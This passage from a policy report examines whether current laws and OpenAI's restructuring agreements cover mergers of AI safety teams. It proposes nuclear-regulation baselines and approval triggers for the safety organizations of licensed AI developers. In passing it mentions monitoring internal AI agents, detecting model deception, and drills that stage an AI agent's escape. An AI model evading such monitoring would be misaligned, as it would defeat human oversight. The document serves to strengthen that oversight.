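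Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, began her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. OpenAI later revised the plan so that its business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and the nonprofit would keep control. In late October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to object, subject to conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes Delaware's conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains that state's conditions. It is a signed agreement that a San Francisco court can enforce and that ends only if both sides consent.

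Much of the agreement concerns the Safety and Security Committee, the group of directors that OpenAI set up in 2024:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but can attend all of its board meetings, and he receives whatever safety information the company's directors receive.
- It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
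- A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send the attorney general this contract and any material amendment.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.

The nonprofit must give California advance notice of two groups of changes. The first is any material change to the committee's authority. The agreement sets no number of days for this notice, so OpenAI could arguably comply by sending a letter the day before. The second group requires at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the special voting rights by which the nonprofit appoints directors, or a move of either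 headquarters out of California. The 21 days don't start until the notice includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. This is close to notice with a waiting period, but the agreement gives the attorney general no express veto, so he would presumably have to go to court to block a change.

Delaware's press release is worded more broadly, saying the state's attorney general will receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". Not For Private Gain goes through the underlying Delaware statement paragraph by paragraph and reports a 21-day list like California's, but without the clause on headquarters. The press release is probably a loose summary of that list, which concerns ownership, mission and voting rights, rather than a requirement that covers the merger of a safety team.

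The agreements also give the attorneys general regular chances to ask questions. Senior company staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations, and the company must publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission. An attorney general who learned from the press that safety teams had merged could ask about it at the next meeting.

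### Whether the conditions reach staff teams

California's agreement protects a committee of directors, but none of its 28 paragraphs mentions a staff safety team, a head of safety or a safety budget. The people who test and monitor models work for the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

The approval right might still reach them, because it covers the company's safety and security "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. Taking away the testing team's separate manager arguably changes a practice and so requires the committee's approval. OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security". The committee's powers also depend on a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which is not public, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's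 Restructuring* (2025).

The best argument against that reading is the agreement's requirement that the approval right be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, about a month after the board resolution. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee voted on that decision. If it didn't, OpenAI can say that approving reorganizations was never part of the practice. If it did, the case that it has a say over later team mergers is much stronger.

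Even on the broader reading, the approval would come from OpenAI's own directors. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. So it does use its power over releases. But its members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff, according to Not For Private Gain. It therefore probably relies on the company's safety teams for most of its information, including information about changes to those teams.

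This dependence exposes a weakness in the notice clause, which applies when the committee's authority changes. Suppose the head of testing has always briefed the committee directly, and after a merger the head of research decides what goes into the briefing. The committee can still halt any release, so its authority has not changed and OpenAI does not have to notify California. But the committee may now hear about a worrying result a week later, or in a milder form. The agreement partly remedies this by requiring the company to lend the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could use this clause to give the committee its own analysts, but not to stop the merger.

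The rule that directors consider only the mission is also limited here because it binds OpenAI's directors, and Sam Altman is the only executive among them. OpenAI's stated reason for the July merger, the faster pace of training and releases, might sound commercial, but the rule may never apply to a reorganization that managers carry out without a board vote.

Critics of OpenAI seem to read the agreements in much the same way. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain graded the company on each commitment and marked several as potentially breached, citing the Hugging Face incident and the committee's apparent lack of staff. The group knew about the turnover among safety staff and mentioned that the head of safety systems had left, but it did not list the merger as a breach of any commitment. Because the group had strong reason to look for breaches, this omission is fairly good evidence that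 the public text covers the board committee but not the safety teams below it.

### The White House accord and federal bills

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so no official can use it to block a merger of safety teams or penalize a company for going ahead, whatever its signatories promised about their internal organization. Neither the MONITOR Act nor Representative Jayapal's charter plan is law, and neither has a known clause on such mergers.

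### One merger under every instrument

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large developer moves its testing, safeguards and monitoring teams under its head of research. Everyone keeps their job. The former head of safety, who reported to the chief executive and could delay a release, now reports to the head of research and can only give advice.

If the developer's framework describes the old reporting line and the power to delay, the company cannot easily dismiss the change as immaterial. It must rewrite the passage and publish it with a justification, by 31 March in California and Illinois. The justification can be one sentence about closer coordination, because no official judges whether the reason is good. If the company has signed the EU Code and confirms its new framework on the day of the move, the AI Office should have the text by 8 March, a week after the teams move.

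If a company's framework describes governance structures only in general terms, the state laws may require nothing when a safety team changes. The EU Code should still require an update, because signatories must describe who is responsible for which risks, though a company could write that description vaguely too.

If the developer is OpenAI, its Safety and Security Committee may have to approve the merger in advance, depending on a contract that isn't public. OpenAI wouldn't have to notify either attorney general unless the committee's own authority changed.

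| Instrument | Publication | Notice to government | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Within 30 days, if the framework changes materially | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, if the framework changes materially | None known; a new state office can make rules | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Within 30 days, if the framework changes materially | Indirect, through audit results from 2028 | None |
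| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | Summary of the framework | Updated framework within five business days | None |
| California agreement (OpenAI only) | Annual report on the mission; no duty specific to teams | Only if the committee's authority changes materially | Possibly by OpenAI's own committee |
| Delaware conditions (OpenAI only) | Annual report on the mission; no duty specific to teams | Not for staff teams, on the likely reading | Possibly by OpenAI's own committee |
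| White House accord | Nothing enforceable | Nothing enforceable | Nothing enforceable |
| Federal bills | Not in force | Not in force | Not in force |

The case also shows that the state laws discourage developers from writing detailed frameworks. A developer that wrote down its reporting line and its safety lead's power to delay a release has to publish an embarrassing amendment when it changes them, and it risks a penalty if it forgets. A competitor with a vaguer framework can make the same change without publishing anything. A company's lawyers would sensibly advise taking the details out of next year's framework. A law could remove that incentive by specifying what a developer has to write down, but SB 53 leaves the contents of "internal governance" to the company.

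## Writing down the safety organization that a licence protects

Judging whether a company has cut its safety work requires knowing what that work was before the change. When the Financial Times and OpenAI disagreed in August 2026 over whether the Preparedness team still existed, outsiders had no list of the team's posts and duties to check either account against. A regulator with the power to approve reorganizations would have the same problem without a baseline, meaning a written description of the company's safety organization that the regulator and the company had accepted before anyone proposed to change it.

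Britain's nuclear operators already keep written descriptions of their safety organizations. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses the country's nuclear sites, and condition 36 of each licence covers the operator's organization. According to ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for its inspectors, the licensee must "provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources" and control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. Licensees support both duties with a "nuclear baseline", which can be a document, a database or a combination. Under the American nuclear rule, the reference point for changes is the operator's quality assurance program description.

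### The nuclear baseline, step by step

According to ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), a baseline shows that the licensee has enough competent people in a suitable structure to keep the site safe, and gives managers a reference point for judging a proposed change. The industry's own guide, the Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), compares the baseline to the safety case that operators write for a plant. Licensees assess the risk before they modify safety equipment, and the Forum wants them to do the same before they change their organization. One of its examples is Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, where people died in a fire and explosion after the company moved key experts away from the plant without properly considering the consequences.

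The licensee first lists every activity that could affect nuclear safety if done badly or not done at all, whether the harm would come immediately or years later. The list includes operating and maintaining the plant, writing safety cases, overseeing contractors and governing safety from a distant head office. It needs a limit, because almost everything in a company supports safety in some remote way. The Forum's example is the canteen that feeds the safety staff. Reviewing every change to the canteen would take attention away from more serious matters.

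The licensee uses this list to work out which roles it needs, then assigns them to posts. ONR expects licensees to go down through the organization until they reach people whose work has no effect on nuclear safety. The baseline therefore includes posts based on their effect on safety, whatever their rank, so a control room operator belongs there and a senior finance manager usually doesn't. One person can hold several roles if they have time for all of them and the roles don't conflict. For example, a person who runs an activity shouldn't also oversee it. The licensee must also define the competence each role requires and be able to show that the people in post have it.

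The licensee next decides how many people the work needs. ONR doesn't accept a staffing level just because it is the current one. An established site can point to evidence, such as a period in which a certain number of maintenance staff kept up with the work without much overtime. A new site can use figures from similar plants or estimate the number from the tasks. Either way, the calculation should include a "utilisation factor", the share of working time for which a person is available after leave, sickness and training. If a task would occupy 12 people full-time and each is available 80 percent of the time, the licensee needs 15 posts (12 ÷ 0.8).

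Nuclear sites also set minimum staffing levels, which might provide just enough people to shut the plant down or respond to an emergency. The baseline should be higher. The Forum describes it as the "fully capable organisation", which can sustain its normal work and cope with foreseeable trouble.

The licensee then compares the posts it needs with the people it has and records the weak points. A common weak point is the "singleton", a post that only one person has the expertise to fill. Others include approaching retirements, conflicting roles and reliance on contractors. In the Forum's sample table, an engineer has no immediate successor, while a policy role that needs one person has four. Counting only total staff would hide the problem, since the three spare policy staff can't do the engineer's job.

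Something similar happened at Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England. ONR (2023) found that one operating unit had filled about 90 percent of its plant engineer posts but was about 42 percent short of reliability engineers, who deal with the long-term ageing of the plant. ONR rated the unit amber, meaning it would seek improvement.

Finally, the licensee updates the baseline as the organization changes and reviews it at least once a year, even if little has happened. Replacing one qualified person with another doesn't normally count as an organizational change, but replacing an employee with a contractor can. ONR also warns about demand growing while staffing stays the same, an obvious risk in AI, where a testing team of constant size may face twice as many releases.

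A baseline can explain too little or be too rigid. ONR's *Sellafield* (2025) reports that inspectors found both faults in Sellafield's emergency organization in July 2025. The baseline included the key emergency roles, but nobody had documented the reasoning behind it, which increased the risk of losing capability in a reorganization. For example, a manager who reads only that a team needs six responders can't judge whether five would be enough.

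Sellafield's separate rules on minimum staffing were too rigid. They often specified particular roles rather than what the group had to be able to do, so the site could treat one absence as a gap in its emergency response even if colleagues could cover it. Some staffing levels were also based on outdated hazards, probably because amending the safety case took so much paperwork. ONR found a disproportionate administrative burden but no increased risk to workers or the public. An AI developer that changes its methods every few months could suffer more from such rules than a nuclear site does.

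The method can still work during planned change, though. ONR's *Hinkley Point B* (2026) describes a power station that was maintaining a "realistic nuclear baseline" during preparations for its dismantling.

### Core safety capability

A licensee can't rely on contractors for all of its safety expertise. ONR expects it to keep a "core safety capability", which ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines as the knowledge, experience and resources that a licensee needs within its own organization to control and oversee nuclear safety at all times. This includes being able to act as an "intelligent customer", which means knowing when it needs outside work, specifying and supervising that work, and judging whether the result is good enough.

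A licensee that has a contractor prepare a safety case doesn't need the expertise to do the detailed analysis itself, but it must be able to check the contractor's data and methods, challenge the conclusions and lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator. ONR generally considers direct employment the most secure source of this capability. It also accepts staff on loan from a parent company and contractors who work under the same arrangements as employees, as long as the licensee has made sure that they can't leave without cover in place. In ONR's view, decisions about contractors have contributed directly to several accidents, including the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010.

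An AI developer might hire an outside firm to test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The firm may do this better than the developer's staff and be more willing to report bad news. But if the developer then dismissed every employee who understood the tests, nobody at the developer could tell whether the firm had tested the right version of the model or missed an obvious method of attack. A baseline like the British one would let the developer outsource the tests as long as it kept a few people who could specify and judge them.

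The same reasoning could apply when a developer gives safety work to AI systems. Even if a model reads all the monitoring records, the company still needs people who can decide what the model should look for, check samples of its decisions and notice when it fails.

### What an AI developer's baseline could contain

A hypothetical baseline for a licensed AI developer could start from the five safety functions, which range from capability testing to advice on releases. The developer would have to describe each one precisely enough for a later comparison, for example by writing "We test every new model for its ability to assist biological, chemical and cyber attacks" rather than "we maintain robust evaluations".

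The baseline would also need to separate these functions from related work, such as fairness or the tone of a chatbot. ONR lets licensees include roles from other subjects in a nuclear baseline only if they can filter those roles out. Under such a rule, when OpenAI formed its Mission Alignment team, it would have had to state whether any of the team's staff performed a safety function.

For each function, the developer would list posts, competences, reporting lines, decision rights and computing resources. It would also record what its safety staff can access. Testers need access to each model well before release, including a version without safeguards, because filters can hide what the model can do. Monitoring staff need logs of what the models did.

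The table compares these measures and the amount of work completed. The ratings are estimates because nobody has used the measures to license an AI developer.

| Measure | Ease of checking | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Very easy, from payroll records | Very easy: relabel product staff as safety staff |
| Posts and competences | Moderate, from records and interviews | Moderate: write loose job requirements |
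| Reporting lines | Easy, from organization charts and pay reviews | Moderate: keep the formal line but let a product manager control the budget |
| Decision rights | Easy on paper, hard in practice until someone uses them | Moderate: appoint a person who never objects |
| Computing resources | Easy, from usage records, once both sides agree on definitions | Moderate: label ordinary research as safety research |
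| Access to models and logs | Easy: ask a tester to open a file | Hard for logs; easier for models, by granting access late |
| Work completed | Moderate, from test reports and dates | Easy: run many simple tests |

Headcount is the most obvious measure, but a poor one to use alone. A developer could move 20 engineers who work on a chatbot's style into a "safety" division and report growth from 60 to 80 people without doing any more safety work. Headcount can also fall while the safety function improves, for example if software takes over the routine work of eight testers and does it better.

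Headcount also doesn't show whether people are overloaded. ONR's *Sellafield* (2025) reports on an October 2025 inspection of two facilities that handle special nuclear materials. The inspectors found that Sellafield understood its baseline and was actively managing it, and gave it a green rating, which requires no formal action. But staff were working excessive hours, and the inspectors advised the company to keep watching for fatigue.

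A review of the whole site three years earlier had a similar result. According to ONR's *Sellafield Site* (2023), inspectors rated the company's arrangements green even though some vacancies were hard to fill and staffing regularly fell below the set minimum, with other measures to compensate. The lead inspector still recommended closer regulatory attention. ONR therefore tells inspectors to check whether staff can realistically do the work, as well as whether posts are filled.

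Protecting access to models and logs probably gives a regulator the most benefit for the effort. An inspector can test that access in minutes, and without it even a large, well-qualified team can do little. Terms on computing resources need more detailed drafting. A promise like the fifth of computing power that OpenAI once offered its Superalignment team would have to specify a fifth of which total, over what period, and whether the team must receive the chips or may only request them.

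### The incentive to promise little

A company that needs permission to cut what it has promised has a reason to promise little. If a developer with 18 testers writes 18 into its baseline, it needs approval to go down to 17, so a careful lawyer would suggest writing 10. Managers might also hesitate to hire a nineteenth tester, in case the regulator came to expect 19. Under state laws such as SB 53, developers already benefit somewhat from keeping their frameworks vague, and a prior approval rule would increase that benefit.

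British licensees gain less from a low baseline because they must have adequate resources whatever the baseline contains. Inspectors can also ask for the evidence behind the numbers. An AI licence could include a similar duty, but it would be harder to enforce because nobody has much evidence about how many people it takes to monitor a company's AI agents. Nuclear sites can draw on comparable plants and years of maintenance records.

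A regulator could reduce the problem by setting minimum contents. Every licensee would have to cover the five functions, give the reporting line of each and name someone with the power to delay a release.

The regulator could also let companies keep a margin of extra staff that they may cut freely. ONR's guidance is a partial precedent, since it lets a licensee state how many staff it needs and then show that it employs more. The developer with 18 testers might justify 15 as its protected number. It could then drop to 15 without asking anyone, provided it updated the record, and hiring a nineteenth tester would create no new obligation.

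This would work only if developers believed that the protected number wouldn't rise just because they hired more people. The regulator would need to commit to raising it only when there is more work to do, for instance because a developer releases more models or its models become more dangerous.

Even then, the regulator has to decide whether 15 is the right number, although the company knows far more about the work. Comparing developers would help, but there are only a few at the frontier and they could all propose low figures. The three testers whose departure the margin allows may also be the most experienced, and competence requirements would catch that only if they were specific. Under commercial pressure, companies that once employed many more people than the minimum might gradually cut staff towards it.

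Decision rights also pose a difficulty because they have no natural margin. The head of safety either can delay a release or can't. A developer that wanted to stay free to reorganize would offer the weakest right the regulator would accept, so the protection would depend almost entirely on how well the regulator had written the minimum.

### A specimen baseline

Ashdown AI is an invented developer with 60 safety staff and up to four major model releases a year. Its licence, regulator and figures are also invented.

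| Function | Work required | Protected posts | Current staff | Basis for the protected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Run 40 tests on each new model; deliver results 10 days before the release decision | 15 | 18 | Work for 12 people at 80% availability |
| Alignment research | Pursue three named projects on detecting and preventing deception by models | 12 | 16 | Four researchers per project, by judgement |
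| Safeguards | Maintain filters on models and the isolated computers used for tests | 10 | 12 | Work for eight people at 80% availability |
| Monitoring | Keep one analyst on duty at all times; investigate serious alerts within 24 hours | 8 | 10 | Six analysts for continuous cover, plus two investigators |
| Release advice | Combine the evidence and recommend release, restriction or delay | 3 | 4 | Head of safety and two analysts |
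| Total | | 48 | 60 | |

These terms apply across the organization:

- Reporting lines: The head of safety reports to the chief executive and may brief the board directly. The leads of the other four functions report to the head of safety.
- Decision rights: The head of safety can delay any release for up to 30 days, and only the board can overrule the delay. The monitoring lead can suspend any internal test immediately.
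- Competences: At least two testers can design tests in each of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.
- Computing resources: Safety staff receive at least 4 percent of the company's chip-hours each quarter. They currently use 5 percent.
- Access: Testers receive each model eight weeks before the release decision, including a version without safeguards. Monitoring staff can read all logs of internal AI agents without asking permission.
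- Contractors: An outside firm runs 10 of the 40 tests. At least three employees can specify those tests and judge the results.
- Automation: An AI system screens all the logs, and analysts check 200 of its decisions each week, chosen at random.
- Known weakness: Only one tester can currently design biological tests. A second is in training and should qualify within six months.
- Review: Ashdown reviews the baseline every year, and also before it exceeds four major releases in a year.

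The monitoring figure is based on a 168-hour week. An analyst who works 40 hours a week with 80 percent availability covers 32 of those hours, so one continuously staffed desk needs 5.25 people, or six in practice.

Ashdown has a margin of 12 posts, but it can't use spare posts in one function to cover losses in another. It may lose three testers without approval. Losing a fourth would take it below the protected number of testers, even if it had just hired five more monitoring analysts. The number of protected posts in alignment research, 12, is the hardest to justify because research has no fixed workload. Ashdown could argue for nine and the regulator for 20, and neither would have much evidence.

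## Choosing the trigger: the US nuclear test of reduced commitments

Ashdown's baseline would show a regulator that something had changed, but not whether the change needed permission. A company of that size might retitle a post, fill a vacancy, merge two small groups and trim a budget in the same month, and a regulator that reviewed all of it would have time for little else. An approval rule therefore needs a trigger, a test that identifies which changes need approval before they are made. For more than forty years, American nuclear regulation has required operators to get approval for changes that reduce their commitments.

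### How the rule works

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors, and the conditions in section 50.54 of its regulations apply to every operating licence. Paragraph (a) concerns quality assurance, the system of audits, inspections and records that an operator uses to check that staff and suppliers design, build and maintain safety equipment properly. Quality assurance staff check the work of the people who run the reactor, so they resemble an AI developer's testers and monitoring analysts more than its alignment researchers.

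Each operator describes its quality assurance program in its Safety Analysis Report, which explains how the plant works and why it is safe. The program must meet the 18 criteria in Appendix B of the regulations. Once the NRC accepts the description, it serves as the baseline for judging later changes. According to the online Code of Federal Regulations, the operator may change the program without prior approval if the change "does not reduce the commitments in the program description". It reports these changes in periodic updates. If a change does reduce the commitments, the operator must get the NRC's approval before making it.

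Suppose an operator commits in its description to auditing a supplier every year. Switching to an audit every two years would reduce that commitment, even if twenty years of audits had found nothing wrong, but switching to one every six months would not. The test compares the new program with the old description, so nobody has to estimate how either change would affect reactor safety.

To request a reduction, the operator must submit every affected page with a letter. In the letter, the operator must identify the change, give the reason for it, and explain why the revised program still satisfies both Appendix B and the commitments the NRC accepted earlier, even though the request is to reduce one of those commitments.

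The change counts as accepted when the operator receives a letter of acceptance from the NRC or when 60 days have passed since the submission, whichever comes first. The rule therefore works as prior approval when the NRC replies in time, and otherwise as notice with a waiting period, after which the operator may go ahead. A refusal within the 60 days presumably stops the change, since the operator still needs approval. This paragraph of the regulation has no provision for pausing the 60-day period while NRC staff wait for answers to their questions.

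Silent acceptance protects operators from a slow regulator, but it would be riskier with a new AI regulator that had only a few specialists. If OpenAI had submitted its July 2026 merger on the day Wired reported it, the 60-day period would have ended on 8 September. During those weeks, the reviewing officials would also have had to deal with the Hugging Face breach and the reported end of the Preparedness team. If they had fallen behind, the merger would have been accepted without anyone reading the submission.

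A promise can also bind a company to more than the legal minimum. In December 1982, staff in one NRC region were told not to cite a radioactive materials licensee for breaking a commitment stricter than the NRC's guidance, as long as the licensee followed the guidance. Another office objected. By June 1983 the agency had adopted the opposite policy, according to the NRC's *Enforcement of License Conditions in Material Licenses*, and inspectors were to cite licensees for breaking their own licence conditions, however strict. This policy is fair to everyone who relied on the promise, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise little.

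### The dispute over the test, 1983 to 2000

The NRC issued the rule on 10 January 1983 because some operators had changed their quality assurance programs without informing the agency, to the point where some of the programs were unacceptable. William Travers, the NRC's executive director for operations, gave this reason in a staff paper he sent to the commissioners, *Partial Granting of Petition for Rulemaking Submitted by the Nuclear Energy Institute* (1998).

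The NRC first had to find out what programs operators were actually running. Operators whose programs had changed since the NRC last saw them had until 10 June 1983 to describe the current version and identify the differences. An AI regulator would probably have to start the same way, since developers would enter the licensing system with organizations that no official had reviewed.

In June 1995 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to replace the test. According to NRC's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (1999), NEI complained that the agency sometimes demanded approval for any change, and that the two sides had long and sometimes unnecessary debates about what counted as a "reduction in commitment". Its examples included changes to the company organization described in an operator's original plan, less frequent audits of matters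 with little bearing on safety, and the adoption of newer national standards.

NEI estimated that these reviews cost the industry more than $1 million a year, which was only about $10,000 for each of the roughly one hundred American reactors then operating. More seriously, it claimed that operators sometimes hesitated to improve their programs because getting approval took so much work. The NRC's summary of the petition lists types of change but doesn't name plants or give the length of any review, so it is hard to tell how often this happened.

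NEI proposed that operators should need approval only for changes that affected the technical specifications (the operating limits in the licence) or raised an "unreviewed safety question". Operators already used this test, under section 50.59, for changes to equipment and procedures. A change raised such a question if it made a known accident more likely or more harmful, made a new type of accident possible, or reduced the margin of safety.

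The NRC received 17 letters about the petition. The eleven from NEI and operators all supported it, while the six from private citizens, two of whom worked in the nuclear field, all opposed it. Some of the citizens didn't think operators should have such broad authority, and some expected operators to cut quality requirements for the casks that store spent fuel. Others saw the petition as part of a wider effort to save money by eliminating safety jobs. The objection that the industry had no effective indicators for monitoring the effects of the changes applies equally well to AI. Without such indicators, an operator that wrongly decided a change was harmless might not discover the mistake until something failed.

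The NRC rejected NEI's test but accepted much of its complaint. Engineers can calculate whether modifying a pump will make it available less often, but the NRC concluded that nobody could do the same for a change in training or in who was responsible for what. After about 25 years of working with the elements of a quality assurance program, its staff knew of no quantitative link between those elements and equipment performance. Travers warned that NEI's test would let operators make changes with serious consequences on their own authority, such as making quality inspectors less independent.

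NEI also argued that a looser rule would free resources for safety. The staff replied that operators would decide how to spend the savings and that the NRC couldn't direct the money to safety.

The staff also considered requiring approval for quality assurance changes that decreased effectiveness, as the NRC already did for security plans, but they expected that wording to cause the same disputes. They rejected a test based on any "departure from commitment", which would not have solved the problem of trivial changes.

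In February 1999 the NRC kept the old test and added six exemptions to it. It considered the amendment uncontroversial, so it used a fast procedure under which a rule takes effect unless someone raises a significant objection. In a companion notice, it estimated that the amendment would save an average of 40 hours of paperwork per response. Six people or organizations commented, and the amendment took effect on 26 April. One commenter asked the NRC to clarify or correct the requirements for the letter accompanying a request, perhaps because of the odd demand described above. The NRC replied that this was outside the amendment's scope but promised to consider it in a later rule. It never wrote that rule, and the wording of the requirement hasn't changed.

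The later rule would have gone much further. Operators could have changed their programs freely as long as they concluded that the programs still met Appendix B and other relevant regulations. In return, they would have had to formally evaluate how well their programs worked. But participants at a workshop in June 2000 said the six exemptions had already reduced their burden significantly. NEI withdrew the rest of its petition, and the NRC dropped its plans for the rule that December, as it announced in *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (2000).

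NEI had asked for a different test but settled for a list of exceptions. This suggests that most of the trouble had come from minor changes, which a regulator can exempt by listing them. NEI may also have found the test it had asked for less attractive once it came with a duty to monitor results.

### The six kinds of change that don't count as reductions

The original rule already let operators correct spelling and make administrative clarifications without approval. Since 1999 they have also been free to make these changes:

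1. Adopt a newer quality assurance standard that the NRC has approved.
2. Use an alternative or exception that the NRC has approved in a safety evaluation, if the reasons for that approval apply to the operator's own plant.
3. Replace specific job titles with generic ones that make clear what the post does.
4. Replace a specific organization chart with a generic chart or a description in words.
5. Delete text that duplicates guides or standards to which the operator is already committed.
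6. Reorganize, as long as the people and groups responsible for quality assurance keep the authority and organizational freedom they need. This includes "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

The exemption for approved alternatives lets one operator benefit from an NRC decision about another. But when asked about newer standards, the NRC made clear that only its own explicit approval counts. If an operator decides for itself that adopting a standard is not a reduction, a second operator can't rely on that decision. An AI regulator would need the same limit. Otherwise one developer could judge its own merger harmless, and its competitors could copy the merger without anyone having reviewed it.

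The exemption for reorganizations matters most here because it applies even if the accepted description contains the old structure. An operator may merge departments, remove a layer of management or change who reports to whom, as long as its quality assurance staff remain independent enough. According to the NRC, these staff must be free to identify quality problems, promote solutions and verify that people carry them out, and they must report to a high enough level of management. The agency stresses keeping the people who do a job separate from those who check it, especially in auditing, inspection and procurement.

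Under a hypothetical AI version of this exemption, Ashdown could merge its safeguards and monitoring teams under one lead who still reported to the head of safety and could still suspend a test. The baseline would need new wording, but the analysts would be as free to object as before, so Ashdown could make the change first and report it later. If Ashdown moved the monitoring team under the head of research, whose experiments the analysts watch, the exemption would not apply, even if every analyst kept the same job and salary.

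Under the American rule, the operator judges whether its staff are still independent enough, and the NRC learns of the change in a later update. The NRC uses the same test for quality assurance in the packaging and transport of radioactive material, where companies report every 24 months on changes that don't reduce commitments. An AI developer on that schedule could misjudge its staff's independence and release several generations of models before an official read about the change.

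The exemption also has a gap, because it covers authority and freedom but not capacity. Suppose an operator has eight independent inspectors and dismisses four. The remaining four are just as independent but have twice the work. Whether the operator needed approval would depend on whether its description had promised eight inspectors and whether a simple cut counts as an "organizational revision". The operator would still have to meet Appendix B, but that is a minimum standard. The gap would be wider in AI, where capacity depends on computing time as well as staff.

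### Part 53 and the current revision of nuclear rules

The NRC kept the test of reduced commitments in Part 53, a voluntary new set of licensing rules for commercial reactors that it affirmed on 25 March 2026. It did so even though Part 53 relies much more on calculated risk than the older rules do (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). For plants in operation, Part 53 has the same six exemptions and 60-day deadline (eCFR, *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*). During siting, construction and manufacturing, the test applies without the list of exemptions, and companies have 90 days to submit changes that don't reduce their commitments.

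Emergency plans have a different trigger under Part 53. An operator needs approval, in the form of a licence amendment, for any "reduction in effectiveness", meaning a change that reduces its capability to perform an emergency planning function. To make a change without approval, the operator must first show by analysis that it causes no such reduction, and must report the change within 30 days after it takes effect. The section contains no 60-day deadline after which silence counts as acceptance.

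An AI rule modelled on this trigger would depend on whether the developer could still perform each safety function, whatever it had promised, and the developer would have to produce the analysis. The trigger may work for emergency plans because operators hold drills, which show whether people can do what the plan requires. An AI developer could test its monitoring similarly, for example by staging an escape by an AI agent and timing the response. A drill for alignment research would be much harder to design.

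The nuclear rules may change further, because a presidential order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. On 1 July 2026 the agency issued a proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would add Appendix T, a voluntary and more flexible alternative to Appendix B for applicants that meet certain conditions. It would also let operators use calculated risk under section 50.59 to show that a change to the plant doesn't need approval.

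The proposal's summary of major provisions lists no change to the test of reduced commitments. The NRC may still need to amend the wording of section 50.54(a), which applies to operators "subject to the quality assurance criteria in appendix B" and so might not cover a plant that used Appendix T. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the commission aimed to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

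### Broken promises or safety significance

A regulator could require a licensed AI developer to get approval for a reorganization when the new organization would deliver less than the developer committed to in its baseline (a test of reduced commitments), or when the change could make serious harm more likely (a test of safety significance). The second test is much harder to apply, although it sounds better because the licence exists to prevent harm.

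The NRC couldn't calculate how a reorganization would affect a reactor, despite decades of operating records and detailed studies of possible accidents. AI developers don't have an agreed list of accidents, let alone a way to calculate how a new reporting line would change the odds of each. A developer could nearly always argue that merging teams adds no measurable risk, and the regulator would struggle to prove otherwise.

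The outcome of a significance test would therefore depend heavily on who had the burden of proof. Almost no reorganization would need approval if the regulator had to show that the change added risk, but most would if the developer had to show that it added none.

A test based on broken promises avoids that problem but can miss real dangers. Suppose a developer promises to keep one monitoring analyst on duty at all times and then runs ten times as many AI agents. It has kept its promise, but the analyst can no longer keep up. A regulator that considered safety significance might notice this, but only if the test covered changes in workload as well as organization.

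Two reorganizations at OpenAI show how the tests can give different results. Suppose OpenAI had held a licence and the regulator had treated the company's public promises as the baseline.

OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the company's computing power. Under a test of reduced commitments, it would have needed approval to dissolve the team in May 2024, unless it had transferred that computing power to whoever took over the research. The exemption for reorganizations in the US nuclear rules wouldn't have helped, because the team lost resources rather than independence.

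Under a test of safety significance, OpenAI could have pointed out that the team studied future systems, so dissolving it probably didn't make any model then in use more dangerous. A regulator looking one year ahead would have let the change through, but might have wanted to review it if it were considering the next ten years.

The merger of July 2026 gives nearly the opposite result. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published that May, didn't specify any reporting lines, so placing the safety teams under a research executive broke no commitment in it. Yet the merger put people who assess models under someone also responsible for research, at a time when OpenAI was training models faster. The company would have had difficulty showing that this added no risk, but if the regulator had been required to show that it did, the merger would have escaped review, as Travers feared would happen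 with the independence of nuclear inspectors.

| Reorganization | Broken promise | Safety significance: regulator must show added risk | Safety significance: developer must show no added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, May 2024 | Approval needed, unless the computing power went to the team's successors | No approval needed | Depends on how far ahead the regulator looks |
| Safety teams merged into research, July 2026 | No approval needed | No approval needed | Approval probably needed |

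The merger falls outside the test of reduced commitments only because OpenAI chose what to publish. If the regulator had set minimum contents for the baseline, OpenAI would have had to state who the head of safety reported to. If that baseline had kept the post outside research, the merger would have counted as a reduced commitment, unless the safety staff remained independent enough to qualify for the exemption.

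OpenAI could then have repeated its stated reason for the merger, that safety work should shape decisions earlier. The regulator could have replied that faster releases create the kind of schedule pressure from which safety staff need protection. It would also have known the old reporting line, so it could have judged how much the merger reduced their independence.

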